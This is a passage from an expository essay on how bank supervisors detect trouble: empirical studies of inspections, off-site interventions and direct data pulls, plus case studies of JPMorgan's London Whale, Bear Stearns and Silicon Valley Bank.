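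Correia and colleagues find the same pattern in confidential data on US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Banks are much more likely to revise an earlier report right after an examination, especially if they are in trouble. Revisions after examinations can account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years, so a model that had only the original figures would have missed much of the decline. Examiners visit troubled banks more often, so the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the revisions, but natural experiments with stricter supervisors also suggest that they did.

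Cole and Gunther's model, however, caught 95% of the failures among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were at least a year old, a higher share than in any other group. If reports quickly became unreliable without examinations, the model should have done worst there. Regulators mostly left healthy banks alone, so failing banks may have stood out more in this group. The banks also knew that examiners would come eventually, which gave them some reason to report honestly. The result suggests that reports can remain useful for a year or more after an examination, but it can't show how accurate they would be if examinations stopped.

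### Are the old results still valid?

Banks' reports now provide some of the information that used to come from examiners. In the 1970s, researchers often put examiners' judgments of individual loans into their models. *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?* (King, Nuxoll and Yeager, 2005) says those judgments added little to the models after 1982, when regulators began to require banks to report overdue loans. A regulator that learns from examinations what to ask can therefore get some of the same information more cheaply by changing the reporting form.

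But models go out of date too. Cole and Gunther say a model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately, and after the early 1990s there were too few. In 2005, the Federal Reserve's failure model still used weights based on failures from the late 1980s and early 1990s. King and colleagues found that failing banks had changed since then. Foreclosed property, one of Cole and Gunther's seven indicators, had been among the best predictors of failure, but from 1995 to 2003 it hardly rose as failure approached. Only 44 banks failed in King and colleagues' later sample, so this is weak evidence about which indicators work now, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that caught 88% of failures in 1988–1990 would do as well today.

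Examinations have also changed since Cole and Gunther's test. Correia and colleagues find that examinations become more than twice as frequent as a bank approaches failure, so the ratings of failing banks should now be more up to date than they were in the 1980s. They also find that ratings strongly predict failure within a year. Some of that accuracy is circular, because supervisors usually decide to close a failing bank, and they often do so soon after giving it a bad rating. A rating of 5 a few months before closure may therefore show that supervisors had already decided to close the bank, and it does not show whether they learned of the problem before it appeared in the bank's reports.

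## What changes in banks' reported risk after an inspection?

Correia and colleagues found that banks often revise their reports just after an examination. But supervisors tend to examine the banks that worry them, and those banks would probably have had to report more bad loans soon even without an examination.

Suppose the agency sent examiners to Milldale in June because it was worried about office loans, and did not inspect a neighbouring bank that lent mostly to dentists. By October, Milldale's reported bad loans have risen from 2% to 5%, while the neighbour's are still at 2%. Milldale's October report would have shown 5% even without the inspection, because its borrowers stopped paying at the end of June. At best, the examiners got the 5% into the report of 30 July, three months earlier.

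Economists usually try to solve this problem by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (change at inspected banks) − (change at uninspected banks)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the two groups and the effect of anything that hits both equally, such as a recession. In the example it still gives the wrong answer, 3 percentage points, because Milldale was heading for trouble and its neighbour wasn't. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the inspections. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the banks' health, such as a staff shortage or an office move, determines which banks supervisors visit.

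An inspection can change a bank's reported risk in three ways. Inspectors may find losses that the bank has hidden or overlooked (detection). The bank may report more honestly afterwards because it fears being caught (deterrence). It may also start making safer loans. Detection and deterrence raise reported risk, while safer lending eventually lowers it, so a change in the reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these caused it.

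### Losses that inspectors found

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) is the closest study to a randomised trial. It covers surprise inspections of Italian mutual banks, which are small local lenders, between 2010 and 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy excluded the banks that had passed its standard tests, about half of the total. A computer program ranked the remaining banks, about 143, and inspectors visited 77 on average. The ranking depended partly on a bank's region, its organisation and the date of its last inspection, and the number of visits in each region depended on how many inspectors were available. The 66 banks that inspectors didn't reach are therefore a good comparison group.

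A team of about five inspectors typically spent 66 days inspecting a bank. They could read a borrower's original application, the documents behind the bank's decision to lend, and emails between the bank and the borrower, none of which the bank had to include in its monthly reports. They could then make the bank reclassify the loan.

After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans, here meaning loans to insolvent borrowers, rose by 3.1% or 3.6% relative to uninspected banks (Passalacqua and colleagues give both figures). At the average uninspected bank, which had €38 million of bad loans, 3.1% would be about €1.2 million. The rise came in the first quarter after the inspection, so the inspection is a more likely cause than the economy. Passalacqua and colleagues also describe the effect as 12% of the stock, but this figure adds up the same gap over four quarters, which seems to count it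 four times.

The two groups had similar amounts of bad loans and capital beforehand, though they differed in profitability, and their bad loans had followed similar paths in the previous year. Comparing inspected banks only with other banks on the same year's list that inspectors visited in a different month gave similar results. But the ranking formula is secret, and it used some information from banks' reports. Supervisors also added about seven banks a year that they had heard bad things about, for example from whistle-blowers, and any of these in the sample would exaggerate the effect. All the banks in the comparison had already done badly on the initial tests, so inspectors might find less at a bank that looks healthy.

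Portugal's inspections were much larger. After the country accepted an international bailout in 2011, its central bank had to check whether the eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets, had been honest about their loans. Supervisors chose the eight by size alone. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, studies two rounds of these inspections. The first, in 2012, covered construction, property and closely related businesses, and the second, in 2013, covered company loans in general. Inspectors reviewed the files of 2,856 borrowers in the first round and 2,206 in the second, choosing most of them at random, and could question the borrowers as well as the bank.

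The inspectors concluded that the banks needed to set aside another €861 million in provisions after the first round and €1.1 billion after the second, both a little over 2% of the loans checked. The work took 347 people 153,000 hours in total, so they found nearly €13,000 of missing provisions per hour. This is the most direct evidence of detection in any of these studies, because the inspectors worked out the shortfall themselves from the loan files. But Portugal was in a deep slump, and estimates of how much a bank will eventually lose on a half-finished block of flats depend partly on judgement.

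Neither study compares an inspection with a serious review from outside. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, a working paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in June 2026, comes closer. It uses confidential data on 81 large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. In 2021 and 2022, the ECB sent inspectors to 22 of these banks, for up to three months each, to examine their commercial property lending. In a "targeted review" of another 15, supervisors assessed the banks' practices from their desks and compared them with each other. The remaining 44 banks had neither.

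Jo and colleagues measured the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank has set aside for losses on commercial property divided by its bad commercial property loans. The table gives their estimates of how much each method raised this ratio compared with banks that had neither. Quarters run from the start of the inspection or, for the review, from when supervisors gave banks the results.

| | On-site inspection | Targeted review |
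|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | +9 points | +1 point |
| Two quarters later | +12 points | +12 points |
| Six quarters later | +20 points | −3 points |
| Eight quarters later | +17 points | −2 points |
| Demands for improvement, per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Share of demands with high or very high severity | 60% | 28% |

The reviews seem to have worked about as well as the inspections for half a year, but then their effect disappeared. The inspections' effect lasted about two years, roughly as long as examiners' findings stay useful for forecasting. Coverage ratios were falling at other banks, so the inspected banks mostly avoided a decline.

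The ECB chose which banks to inspect because of their risks, and Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not definite effects. Without controls for the banks' characteristics, the average effect of an inspection was about the same size but not statistically significant. The inspected banks also received more demands, and more serious ones. A bank that has to increase its provisions will do so whether its supervisor learned of the shortfall from a loan file or from a reporting form, so the ECB's figures can't show how much of the effect came from supervisors seeing more information and how much from the additional demands.

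The coverage ratio can also be misleading. Suppose Milldale has set aside $120 million against its $200 million of bad loans, a ratio of 60%. Inspectors make it reclassify the other $300 million as bad and set aside another $100 million. Milldale's report is now more accurate, but its coverage ratio has fallen by 16 percentage points, to 44% ($220 million against $500 million). The ratio therefore better measures whether banks set aside enough for loans they had already reported as bad than whether inspectors found new ones.

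### Did banks report more honestly afterwards?

If inspections deter misreporting, a bank should also report more honestly on loans that the inspectors didn't check. The Portuguese inspections provide a test because the first round covered only some industries.

Bonfim and colleagues studied how banks treated "zombie" firms, mainly those whose debts exceeded their assets. A bank can lend such a firm the money to keep up its payments, so the loan never defaults and the bank never has to report a loss. To isolate the effect of inspections, they compared inspected banks with other banks lending to the same firm, zombies with healthier customers of the same bank, and lending before and after the inspections. An inspected bank became about 4 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie, a drop of about a fifth.

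The inspectors only made the banks set aside more money, without telling them to drop any customer. The banks then had less reason to keep lending to zombie firms. In the 2012 round, banks cut back on refinancing zombies only in the industries that the inspectors had covered. If the inspections had deterred the banks more generally, refinancing should have fallen in other industries too. This is strong evidence that the inspections worked through detection rather than deterrence, and a bad sign for any regulator that hopes to keep a firm honest by inspecting one part of it. The banks may have thought the 2012 inspections were a one-off, though inspectors returned within a year to look at the rest.

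Bonfim and colleagues also mention research by Haselmann and others that is more encouraging about reporting. It found that European banks under the ECB's direct supervision reported higher probabilities of default than other banks lending to the same firm. Direct supervision may have deterred banks from understating risk, or the ECB may have corrected more of their estimates.

The clearest evidence that inspections improve later self-reports is about money laundering. Italian banks must report suspicious customer transactions to a government financial intelligence unit. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. After an inspection, a bank filed about 18% more of these reports than similar banks that had not been inspected.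 The increase averaged 3.6 reports a quarter, but most of it came from the larger banks, and the typical bank filed only two reports a quarter in total.

More reports aren't necessarily better, because a bank that fears a fine can protect itself by reporting almost everything, which makes the important reports harder to find. But the intelligence unit rates the risk of each report itself, and the number it rated high-risk grew by about as much as the number it rated low-risk. The inspected banks had therefore found more transactions worth looking at. The share of reports that the banks themselves labelled high-risk also rose by about 7 percentage points, but the share that the unit rated high-risk showed no clear rise. Some banks may have used the label more often to look keen.

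Nearly all of the increase came from banks where the inspection led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Banks inspected without such action hardly changed their reporting. This fits the condition for honest reporting, qF ≥ g, in which a check deters a bank only if a penalty may follow. However, supervisors usually act against banks with poor compliance, which had the most room to improve. Supervisors also did not choose which banks to inspect at random. Gara and colleagues therefore matched inspected banks with others of similar size, region and past reporting, but unmeasured differences might explain some of the result.

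Reporting a customer also costs a bank much less than admitting a loss of its own, so g in the condition is small for suspicious transactions and can be very large for bad loans. A reprimand that improves reports about customers may not be enough to make Milldale downgrade $300 million of office loans.

### Did banks take fewer risks?

In Italy, inspected banks cut their total lending by about 2.5% and took seven quarters to return to the previous level. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the whole cut fell on weak borrowers, and credit moved to healthier ones. They identify weak borrowers mainly as firms whose loans a bank had reclassified within a quarter of the inspection, so a cut in lending to these firms is unsurprising. Stronger evidence is that the firms a bank took on after an inspection were less risky, on average, than those it had taken on before. Directors were also more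 likely to leave the board, and banks hired more staff to monitor their own lending. These changes suggest that some banks became more careful, and didn't just correct the loans that inspectors had criticised.

If inspections make banks more careful, banks should take more risk when supervisors stop coming. Something like this happened in the American South in 1983. At the time, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which traditionally took deposits and made home loans. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Most who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, and only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. A few years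 later, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, Dallas had a better airport, and the Arkansas senator who had helped to block the move had died. This independence matters because, as Manela (2018) notes in a discussion of the paper, bad economic conditions could both increase risk and reduce supervision, which would make lax supervision look more harmful than it was.

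Kandrac and Schlusche focused on federally chartered thrifts, which faced nearly identical rules everywhere. About 170 of them were in the region. Compared with thrifts elsewhere, those that had lost their supervisors increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital ratios look better. Many had so little capital that even modest losses on the extra investments would have brought them close to insolvency.

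The tricks are also evidence of deterrence, since the thrifts reported less honestly when nobody was likely to challenge them. According to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche, the thrift board in Washington brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks in 1986. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the extra risk-taking then stopped. However, oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which must have put some Texan lenders off property regardless of supervision.

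Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether the regional economy had caused the risk-taking by looking at commercial banks, which had different supervisors, in the same states. They found no similar pattern. But the comparison is imperfect because commercial banks in Texas were also losing examinations, and losing half of the examinations may do much less harm than losing almost all of the supervisors. Thrifts had also recently gained the right to make many kinds of risky property investment, so they had more opportunity to take excessive risks.

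Most of the thrifts' examiners stayed at first, although the disruption reduced the number of examinations until 1986. These examiners worked for Washington and mainly checked the books against the rules. They did not judge what a loan was worth, and they could not tell a thrift to write one down. The supervisors who resigned had judged each thrift's managers and assets and pressed its directors to make changes. Access to the books was apparently not much use without people who could interpret them and act, though the fall in examinations makes it impossible to be sure.

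The COVID-19 pandemic also interrupted visits, but US examiners continued their work remotely. In *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Shin compared banks far from their supervisor's local office with banks near it. The idea is that examiners know a lot about nearby banks informally, so losing the visits should matter more for distant ones. The distant banks moved into riskier assets and became less cautious in preparing for loan losses. Those that made their loans riskier were also less profitable, especially if they had little capital.

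Distant banks probably differ from nearby ones in other ways, such as being more rural, and the pandemic did not affect every local economy equally. Still, Shin's result is a warning about remote supervision. Small banks may have fewer internal reports to read remotely than the largest ones, and examiners may learn more about them by walking around and asking questions. Supervisors can also influence risk-taking without a visit. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied interventions in Brazil that the supervisor's software triggered.

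### From corrected loans to earlier warnings

When a bank reclassifies a loan, its report becomes more accurate, but the regulator does not necessarily get an earlier warning that the bank will fail. To provide that warning, the new information would have to reach the regulator before the bank would have reported it anyway, and it would have to distinguish banks that later failed from those that survived. The studies of inspections in Italy, in Portugal and by the ECB were not designed to predict failures.

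In Italy, at least, inspections probably did reveal losses earlier than banks would have reported them on their own. The gap in reported bad loans between inspected and uninspected banks opened within a quarter and apparently did not close in the following quarters. It would have closed if the uninspected banks had soon reported similar losses. Without inspections, some of the losses might have stayed hidden for a long time.

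But the corrections were small on average. The average uninspected bank in the Italian study had lent €384 million, so €1.2 million of newly recognised bad loans would be about 0.3% of its lending, compared with 3% at Milldale. A correction of 0.3% would rarely move a bank far up a list like Cole and Gunther's. A few Italian banks may have had much more to hide, and those would be the ones that mattered, but the average doesn't show how many there were.

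Later defaults also do not prove that inspectors were right about a loan. In Portugal, zombie firms became 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to default within a year of their bank's inspection. Bonfim and colleagues think this happened because the banks had stopped refinancing them. Some of these firms might have survived if their banks had kept lending.

The only evidence here about failures comes from the thrifts. Those that had lost their supervisors were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the deposit insurer more. In the published version of their paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) attribute the extra cost partly to longer delays in closing thrifts that were already insolvent. The two remaining field supervisors may not have known which thrifts were insolvent, or may have known but not had time to act.

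## Can a regulator take data directly from a firm's systems?

Software could now collect loan records overnight from almost 500 thrifts, more than two field supervisors could have visited. How much a regulator gains depends on what the firms do to the records before the software collects them.

*From data reporting to data-sharing*, a Financial Stability Institute paper by Crisanto, Kienecker and colleagues (2020), breaks ordinary reporting into four steps. A bank records its business in its own databases. It picks out the items a report needs, such as the size of each loan and the number of days it is overdue. It then follows the regulator's instructions to turn these items into the figures on the form, and finally sends the form. Two banks can interpret the same instruction differently, so identical loans may produce different reports.

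In a data pull, the regulator takes over the last step from the firm. If it extracts individual records, it can also take over the third step, adding them up. Crisanto and colleagues looked at ten financial authorities that were modernising their reporting, and only the National Bank of Rwanda was already pulling data.

### Rwanda's data pull

According to the World Bank's *Leveraging ‘suptech’ for financial inclusion in Rwanda*, more than 400 savings cooperatives were set up in the country in 2009, and phone companies began to offer financial services the following year. This gave Rwanda's central bank many more firms to watch. The bank worked with a software company to build a data warehouse, a large database that combines records from many firms.

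For daily data, a script at the bank copies records from its main system into a separate database, which the bank also runs. The bank then sets a "readiness flag" to signal that the day's data are complete. The central bank's software extracts the data over an encrypted connection, checks them for errors and stores them in the warehouse for its staff to analyse.

The National Bank of Rwanda's *Directive Nº 2500/2018* (2018) lists 64 sets of data that banks must provide. Twenty-two are due daily, including customer accounts, frauds and incident reports, and most of these must be ready by ten the next morning. Details of loans and collateral are due monthly, and capital figures quarterly. Under this timetable, the agency would have seen Milldale's downgrades in the first week of March, at about the same time as a resident team, rather than on 11 February. Even this assumes the loan records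 include the bank's own grades, since none of the 64 sets is a watch list.

A separate regulation from the National Bank of Rwanda (2018) makes each firm responsible for the accuracy of the data the central bank extracts. A firm that finds a mistake must correct it in later data without changing what it has already provided, so the central bank can always see what the firm first reported.

But the directive's penalties are tiny. A bank that provides false or incomplete data pays a fine of 50,000 Rwandan francs (less than $60 at the time) per day for each data set, starting only after the central bank notifies it of the problem. In the condition for honest reporting, qF ≥ g, pulling data directly may raise q, but F is close to zero unless other laws add to it.

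Rwanda's data pull may also cover fewer firms than it seems to. Crisanto and colleagues count more than 600 institutions, but *Regulatory and Supervisory Technologies for Financial Inclusion* reports that the savings cooperatives could still send Excel files because their computers couldn't support a pull. If the 600 include the cooperatives, most of the country's institutions may be sending the data themselves.

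Even at the banks, the central bank can't look at whatever it likes. Each bank knows which fields the software will read, prepares the copy of its data and declares it ready. The central bank does take the data itself, but in some ways this leaves the firm with more control than the New York Fed's arrangement, in which supervisors could log in to a bank's internal reporting systems and browse.

The project also led firms to clean up their customer records, and some digitised their loan applications. CGAP's *granular data for more equitable financial systems* describes a dashboard that uses the warehouse to give weekly figures on how many Rwandans use financial services. None of this shows whether the central bank now finds weak banks sooner.

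### More detailed pushes

Austria's central bank has standardised the third step without extracting data from banks' systems. It agreed with the banks on a common model of the data they should hold and on exact rules, written much like computer code, for turning those data into reports. One rule is for working out whether a loan is ninety days overdue, and two banks that apply it to the same loan should get the same answer.

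Since 2014, the central bank has also collected "smart cubes", which are tables broken down in so many ways that it can add up the figures for different purposes. A cube showing Milldale's loans by industry and region could reveal the $300 million of doubtful office loans only if it also broke them down by grade. A shared platform, run by a company called Austrian Reporting Services, connects the banks' systems with the central bank's. This arrangement is a very detailed push. Some descriptions treat it as a pull, but Crisanto and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Austrian central bank, do not.

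Two well-known American systems also rely on firms to send the data. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers send the details of each order, cancellation and trade to a central database, generally by the next morning. Regulators can then search the whole market without asking any firm for its records. The database covers trading activity but not risk managers' assessments of it. The Federal Reserve's liquidity report, FR 2052a, breaks down the cash that a large bank expects to receive and pay out, by type and date. The largest banks file it every business day, using categories the Federal Reserve has defined.

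A daily push can thus be as fresh and detailed as a pull, and fresher than Rwanda's monthly loan data. The potential advantage of a pull is letting the regulator look at something new without warning the firm, but Rwanda's system, with its published list of fields, does not seem to allow this.

### From data to an intervention in Brazil

A regulator that takes data directly from a firm's systems still has to spot signs of trouble in it. Software that helps supervisors collect or analyse data is called supervisory technology, or SupTech. Prenio, of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that fewer than half of the authorities with working SupTech tools had any for assessing financial risk.

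Brazil's central bank has had supervisory software since the end of 2010, but the software does not take data directly from banks' systems. Degryse and colleagues explain that such software generally analyses the reports that banks file. Brazilian banks must file balance sheets monthly or quarterly, and inspectors also visit them every one to three years.

The software compares a bank with its past, so a sharp fall in capital could trigger an alert even if the bank still has more than the legal minimum. It also compares the bank with similar ones, and might flag a fall in profits that they didn't share. Finally, it checks whether the bank's figures are consistent, for example whether the deposits at its branches add up to the total it reports. These examples are hypothetical because the central bank keeps the actual rules secret.

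After an alert, analysts in a monitoring unit describe the concern to the supervisors, who collect more information from the bank and decide what to do. The supervisors may email or visit the bank. The intervention is confidential and carries no penalty. Degryse and colleagues compare it to the "matters requiring attention" that the Federal Reserve sends to US banks. Half of the Brazilian cases were resolved within 25 days.

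Degryse and colleagues studied 1,285 banks and other lenders, of which 204 had at least one intervention between 2010 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences and controlled for characteristics such as size and capital. Over the two years after an intervention, reported bad loans averaged an extra 0.8% of a bank's total assets, or about a fifth of the average bank's bad loans. At Milldale, a rise of a fifth would take reported bad loans from $200 million to $240 million, compared with $500 million on its credit officers' watch list.

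| Outcome | Change after an intervention |
|---|---|
| Reported bad loans | Up about 20% |
| Money set aside for loan losses | Up about 20% |
| Capital and total lending | No clear change |
| Credit to borrowers already behind on payments | Down 3–5% |
| Interest rates for those borrowers | Up about 10% (from 20% to 22%, say) |
| Length of loans to those borrowers | Down about 15% |

The last three rows compare borrowers who were behind on their payments with the same bank's other borrowers. Firms that had fallen behind could not fully replace the lost credit at other banks. Their employment and revenue fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of reliance on the affected banks, although the revenue estimate is only marginally significant. The average borrower was unaffected.

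The software picks banks that look unusual, so this comparison is much further from a randomised trial than the Italian inspections were. The banks with interventions were larger and less profitable than the others, and had less capital. Some may have been like Milldale, with bad loans that were about to appear in their reports anyway. Degryse and colleagues answer that the two groups' bad loans had followed similar paths for nine months before the interventions, and that matching each bank with a similar one gave similar results. But Milldale's reported bad loans also looked normal until its borrowers stopped paying.

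Better evidence comes from borrowers who had loans from several banks. After an intervention, a bank lowered its ratings of its riskiest borrowers, and the new ratings were closer to those other banks gave the same firms. This suggests the bank had been too generous. Very few of the interventions were about lending, and the results hold when those few are excluded, so supervisors were not just pointing out particular bad loans.

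Still, it is odd that interventions as mild as an email had a larger measured effect than a 66-day inspection in Italy, where bad loans rose by about 3%. The two studies define bad loans differently, which may explain some of the gap, but part of the 20% effect is probably losses that would have occurred anyway. Lending was affected less than after inspections, as one would expect.

Degryse and colleagues think the interventions worked by changing what banks believed the supervisor knew and wanted. They find clearer effects when the problem was a breach of the rules, when experienced supervisors handled it and when the bank was far from a central bank office. But the estimate for nearby banks is so imprecise that the effect on them could easily have been just as large.

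Other banks in the same municipality also reported about 12% more bad loans after an intervention, though supervisors had not contacted them. They may have heard about the intervention and reported more honestly. But the comparison does not rule out a local recession that raised bad loans at all of these banks and triggered the alert.

In a discussion of the paper by Degryse and colleagues, Oana Peia pointed out that the comparison group included these neighbouring banks, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Leaving them out did not change the main results. She suggested that banks that had triggered an alert but faced no action would be a better comparison group, because they would help separate the effect of the intervention from that of whatever had triggered the alert. She also wondered why so few banks had a second intervention. The first may have had a lasting effect,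 or banks may have learned to avoid triggering alerts. The effect on reported bad loans faded after 15 to 18 months, which makes the first explanation less likely.

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *Technological Innovation in Bank Supervision*, call their work the first empirical analysis of how SupTech influences banks' behaviour. The study measures the effect of supervisors acting on an alert, not the effect of access to data, because the central bank used the same software to monitor banks with and without interventions and had the same kind of access to both. It doesn't test whether alerts came before bank failures, or how long before.

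No study seems to have compared how early regulators find trouble when they take data directly from firms' systems with how early they find it when firms send the data. Rwanda uses both methods, but comparing them there would be difficult because the firms that send Excel files are small cooperatives, while those whose data the regulator takes directly include the country's largest banks.

### What a data feed can miss

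A regulator can't combine records from hundreds of banks unless the banks all mean the same thing by "overdue" or "office loan". Agreeing on definitions takes years, and old computer systems make them expensive to adopt, especially for small firms. Many large banks couldn't quickly add up their own risks during the 2007–2009 crisis. After the crisis, regulators helped introduce a standard code for each company, which would make it easier to find the landlord who had borrowed from two parts of Milldale. But somebody would still have to link his companies' codes to him.

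Even with standard definitions, the data can be wrong, because the firm still enters them and the regulator copies whatever ratings the firm has recorded. Software can catch some errors by comparing the ratings that several banks give the same borrower, but this doesn't work for a borrower with only one bank.

Examiners can also check a sample of the records against the original loan files. If a share s of the bank's lending has the wrong grade, and examiners draw n loans at random, giving each dollar of lending an equal chance, they will pick at least one wrongly graded loan with probability

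1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Milldale's $300 million is 3% of its lending, so 50 draws would include at least one of these loans 78% of the time, and 100 draws 95% of the time. Choosing by dollars matters because the $300 million might be only ten large loans among thousands of small ones. The examiners would also have to recognise the problem from the file, which is harder than checking a date or an amount. But they could check the files in days, and the bank would not know in advance which ones they would choose. Spot checks would give a firm a reason to keep its records accurate, provided the penalties were much larger than Rwanda's.

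Some important information is not in any database. Crisanto and colleagues note that detailed records can't replace reports that depend on a bank's forecasts, prices or judgements about risk. New risks are even harder to capture, because no field exists for them. Rwanda's central bank has the power to add fields, but a regulator would first have to learn in some other way about something like the informal credit promises Tarullo describes.

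Two kinds of software partly get around this. One kind makes comparisons, like Brazil's, and can flag an unusual fall in profits without a theory of what caused it. The other analyses text. According to Degryse and colleagues, the central banks of Italy and Thailand analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings, and Spain's searches credit files for loans that banks may have wrongly classed as healthy. A tool like Spain's might have found Milldale's office loans if the credit officers had written down why they were worried.

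Collecting so much data may also lead people to blame the regulator when a firm fails. Crisanto and colleagues warn that the public might come to expect a regulator with very detailed records to prevent every failure. If Milldale failed and the downgrades had been on the agency's servers since February, the agency would have to explain why it had not acted on them. Rwanda's regulation leaves the firm responsible for the accuracy of its data, but that would be a weak defence for the agency if the data had been accurate.

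## Why have supervisors with inside access still missed failures?

Supervisors with inside access can still miss a failure because the firm withholds information, or because they don't read what they receive, misjudge it, or understand it but fail to make the firm act. If Milldale failed after its downgrades had sat on the agency's servers for months, more access would not have saved it.

Let r be the chance that a warning reaches the supervisors, and let n, j and a be the chances that they then notice it, judge it correctly and act on it, provided that everything before went right. The chance that the warning leads to action is

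r × n × j × a

Suppose the agency completes each of the last three steps 80% of the time. If half of the important warnings reached it through banks' reports, it would act on 26% of all important warnings. If direct access let it receive every one, it would act on 51%, but still miss almost half. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But official investigators have examined three well-known cases in enough detail to show where things went wrong.

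### JPMorgan, 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades. One London trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised the bank, had about 65 examiners there. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated the losses and published its report in March 2013.

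In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new model, which cut the measured risk by about half and ended the breach. The office also told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the portfolio tripled during the first quarter, to a face value of $157 billion.

Around the beginning of March, another of the bank's measures put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. A risk manager dismissed this as garbage. The traders had meanwhile begun to value their positions too favorably, which hid more than $400 million of losses by the middle of March. From January through April, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times.

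The OCC saw only some of this. JPMorgan had not explained how large and risky the portfolio was, left the office's detailed results out of standard reports, and stopped sending some monthly reports. It also once stopped sending daily profit-and-loss reports from its investment bank, a separate division, for about two weeks. But the OCC didn't notice that the monthly reports had stopped, and it didn't investigate the limit breaches, which appeared in reports it did receive. After newspapers wrote about the Whale on 6 April, examiners asked the bank about the trades and at first accepted its assurances. On 10 May JPMorgan announced a loss of $2 billion.

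The bank withheld information, and the OCC neglected some of the information it had. A nightly pull of the office's positions would have shown the portfolio growing when the bank had said it would shrink. It would have been less useful for spotting the hidden losses, because it would have copied the traders' own prices. An examiner could also have done a lot with the reports alone by asking in January why the office's measured risk had suddenly halved. JPMorgan absorbed the losses and still made a record profit that year, but a smaller bank could not have absorbed them.

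### Bear Stearns, 2008

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a programme to supervise whole investment-banking groups. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* describes it as a voluntary scheme for firms whose structure left them without a legal supervisor. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, joining allowed the firms' European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union. In return, SEC staff regularly met the firms' risk managers and saw internal risk reports written for senior managers.

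Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision program at the end of 2005. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that SEC staff had known about most of the firm's weaknesses, including its concentration in mortgage securities, its assets of about 33 times its equity, and its poor management of mortgage risk. Before Bear joined, staff had also noted that it did not regularly review its value-at-risk models. They did not make it reduce any of these risks.

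Two of Bear Stearns's hedge funds collapsed in the summer of 2007 after betting on mortgages. SEC staff asked whether Bear was thinking of raising capital but didn't press it to do so, formally or informally. Its capital stayed above the 10% minimum. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused to renew their loans, and Bear's cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in three days. That weekend it agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan.

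The SEC's supervisors had the information on Bear Stearns and understood at least part of it, but didn't act. SEC chairman Cox (2008), in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, blamed the programme's voluntary design. He said that firms could withdraw whenever they liked, which weakened the programme's authority. The SEC also had no power to make Bear Stearns raise capital. Its position was therefore rather like that of an invited assessor, although it was a government agency.

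That can't be the whole explanation, because the staff could have pressed Bear to raise capital and apparently never tried. It is also easier to know that a firm owns too many mortgages than to foresee that its lenders will all stop lending in one week. The SEC division that ran the programme replied that the episode raised questions about the supervision of every kind of financial institution. Cox closed the programme in September 2008, when it had no investment-bank groups left to supervise.

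### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) could not opt out of supervision, and the Federal Reserve could give it orders. Tarullo calls it an almost textbook example of a bank that needed watching. It had quadrupled in size in a few years, and its customers were mostly start-ups and technology companies. Of its deposits, 94% were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so most of its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

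SVB had put much of this money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but they lost value as interest rates rose. The size of the loss depends on a bond's duration, D, which is roughly the average time in years until it pays out:

percentage fall in price ≈ D × rise in interest rates

The average duration of SVB's bonds was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by about 6%, and a two-point rise by about 12%. Under the rules for all but the largest banks, these losses did not reduce SVB's official capital unless it sold the bonds.

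| Date | What happened at the bank | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Deposits had grown very fast | Criticised how the bank managed its liquidity risk |
| During 2022 | Interest rates rose, and the bank gave up its hedges against them. When its risk models gave bad results, it changed the assumptions | Took no quick, tough action over the models |
| July 2022 | The bank's own stress test showed too little cash for a thirty-day outflow | Apparently accepted that the shortfall was only "operational" |
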